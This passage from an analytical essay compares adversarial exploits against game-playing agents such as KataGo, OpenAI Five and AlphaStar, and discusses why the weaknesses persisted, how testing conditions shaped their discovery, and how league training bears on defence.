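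The one-on-one bot also resembles KataGo in that fixing one weakness left others. After its weakness to the wand was fixed, visitors to The International still beat it with other cheap items. KataGo learned to handle the rings it had trained on, then lost to rings of a slightly different shape. Tseng and colleagues say that people can barely tell these shapes apart and find them all about equally easy to defend against.

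Rare situations therefore explain how such a weakness arises better than why it lasts. If OpenAI had added the ten-win team's games to Five's training, Five would probably have learned to beat that team's exact plan. The Go results suggest that a variation, such as different heroes or a later attack on the ancient, might still have worked.

KataGo also greatly overestimated its chances in games it was about to lose. In a sample of 250 games, the version without search put its chance of winning above 99.5% after its final move, but it won 1.2% of them. OpenAI could have checked whether Five's estimates were as wrong in the 42 games it lost, but it has not published those estimates. If they stayed high until the last minute, that would suggest Five did not detect the threat to its ancient. If they fell early, Five may have detected the threat but not learned how to stop it.

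### Differences that come from the games

Go gives players time to think, and a stone always lands where the player puts it. Pelrine still had to control enough of the rest of the board to win, but nobody could rush him into a clumsy move. The ten-win team needed five people to carry out its plan in real time. An exploit of an equally serious weakness would therefore be harder to copy in Dota than in Go, so a weekend without copies of a winning method would be much stronger evidence in Go that the method depended on the players' skill.

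Go also has no hidden information. Every stone was visible when KataGo lost its ring, so it must have misjudged the position. In StarCraft, an agent can make a reasonable guess about an unseen army and still lose, which makes it harder to tell a mistake from bad luck. But the ring attack works without hidden information, so hidden information cannot fully explain weaknesses of this kind.

The real-time agents also had very little time for search, and Five would have had to guess what its unseen opponents were doing before it could look ahead. The fairest comparison is therefore with KataGo playing without search, which lost every game to the ring attack and nearly every game to the early-passing trick. Some of the real-time agents' mistakes may have been shallow ones that a little search would prevent, such as AlphaStar spending about five minutes trying to put a base where the game would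 not allow one.

A recent experiment with the card game *Legends of Code and Magic* suggests that search can also protect agents in games with hidden information. *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks in Legends of Code and Magic* (2026) reports that agents that were closely matched against each other differed by 28 points when each faced a new opponent trained to beat it. The paper credits the difference to its agent's search. The researchers trained only one such opponent per agent, so some of the gap could be chance. Players also take turns in this game, so an agent has far more time to search than Five did.

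An agent's strength also affects how easily an exploit can be recognized. KataGo is so much better than any human that Pelrine's 14 wins are hard to explain without an exploit. Many of AlphaStar's ladder opponents could beat it without one, so a win that did use an exploit could easily have looked ordinary. This difference probably comes mostly from the games, since StarCraft was harder for the programs of the time to master. Five was closer to KataGo in strength relative to humans, at least when games were limited to its 17 heroes.

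### Differences that come from how the tests were run

KataGo's developers published the program along with earlier versions from its training, so Wang and colleagues could play it millions of times, train their exploiter against weak versions first, and test the finished attack over a thousand games. OpenAI and DeepMind could have done all of this with their own agents but let outsiders do very little of it.

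Even with more time, the public might not have found all of Five's weaknesses. Many enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, none of them had found the ring weakness. If players missed a weakness this large in three years, the public could easily have missed some of Five's in four days in the Arena. But people did find a way to beat Five in those four days, so at least one of its weaknesses was probably easier to find than KataGo's. The players' aims also differed, since OpenAI had invited the public to beat Five, while most people used KataGo to practise or to analyse their games.

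OpenAI probably had enough computing power for an algorithmic attack on Five. Wang and colleagues' ring exploiter used about 14% as much computing power as KataGo's training. The same share of Five's 770 petaflop/s-days would be about 110, less than the 150 that OpenAI used for Rerun. An exploiter might have needed more than that because Dota has long games and many possible actions, but OpenAI could have started it from an earlier copy of Five instead of from random play.

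Published game records also helped the Go exploit spread. Pelrine learned the ring attack by reading them, and other players used it soon afterwards. Players who wanted to copy the ten-win team had no known replays to study, and AlphaStar's ladder replays came out too late to use. The table therefore lacks evidence of transfer mostly because of how the companies ran their tests.

Tseng and colleagues judge a Go program by whether it makes losing mistakes that a human would not, how much computing power an attacker needs to beat it reliably, and whether more thinking time helps it resist. The games against OpenAI Five and AlphaStar give evidence only on the first, because nobody measured how much computing power an attack would need and neither agent had a way to use extra thinking time.

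An attack on AlphaStar would have been especially informative, because its training differed most from KataGo's. Wang and colleagues list AlphaStar's league among the methods that may resist exploiters better than plain self-play. Tseng and colleagues also suggest training with a population of agents, or letting the defender keep learning while people attack it. Vinyals had wanted the latter for AlphaStar after the game against MaNa.

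AlphaStar's league might not have been enough. Tseng and colleagues also trained a defender to fix weaknesses that exploiters found, and after nine rounds a new exploiter still beat it. DeepMind used three times as much hardware for exploiters as for main agents, whereas Tseng and colleagues needed a ratio of 18 to 1. The small Street Fighter league that Li and colleagues trained did not stop a new exploiter either. But AlphaStar's league was far larger and began from human games, while KataGo learned from self-play alone, so AlphaStar may have practised against a wider range of odd attacks than KataGo did.
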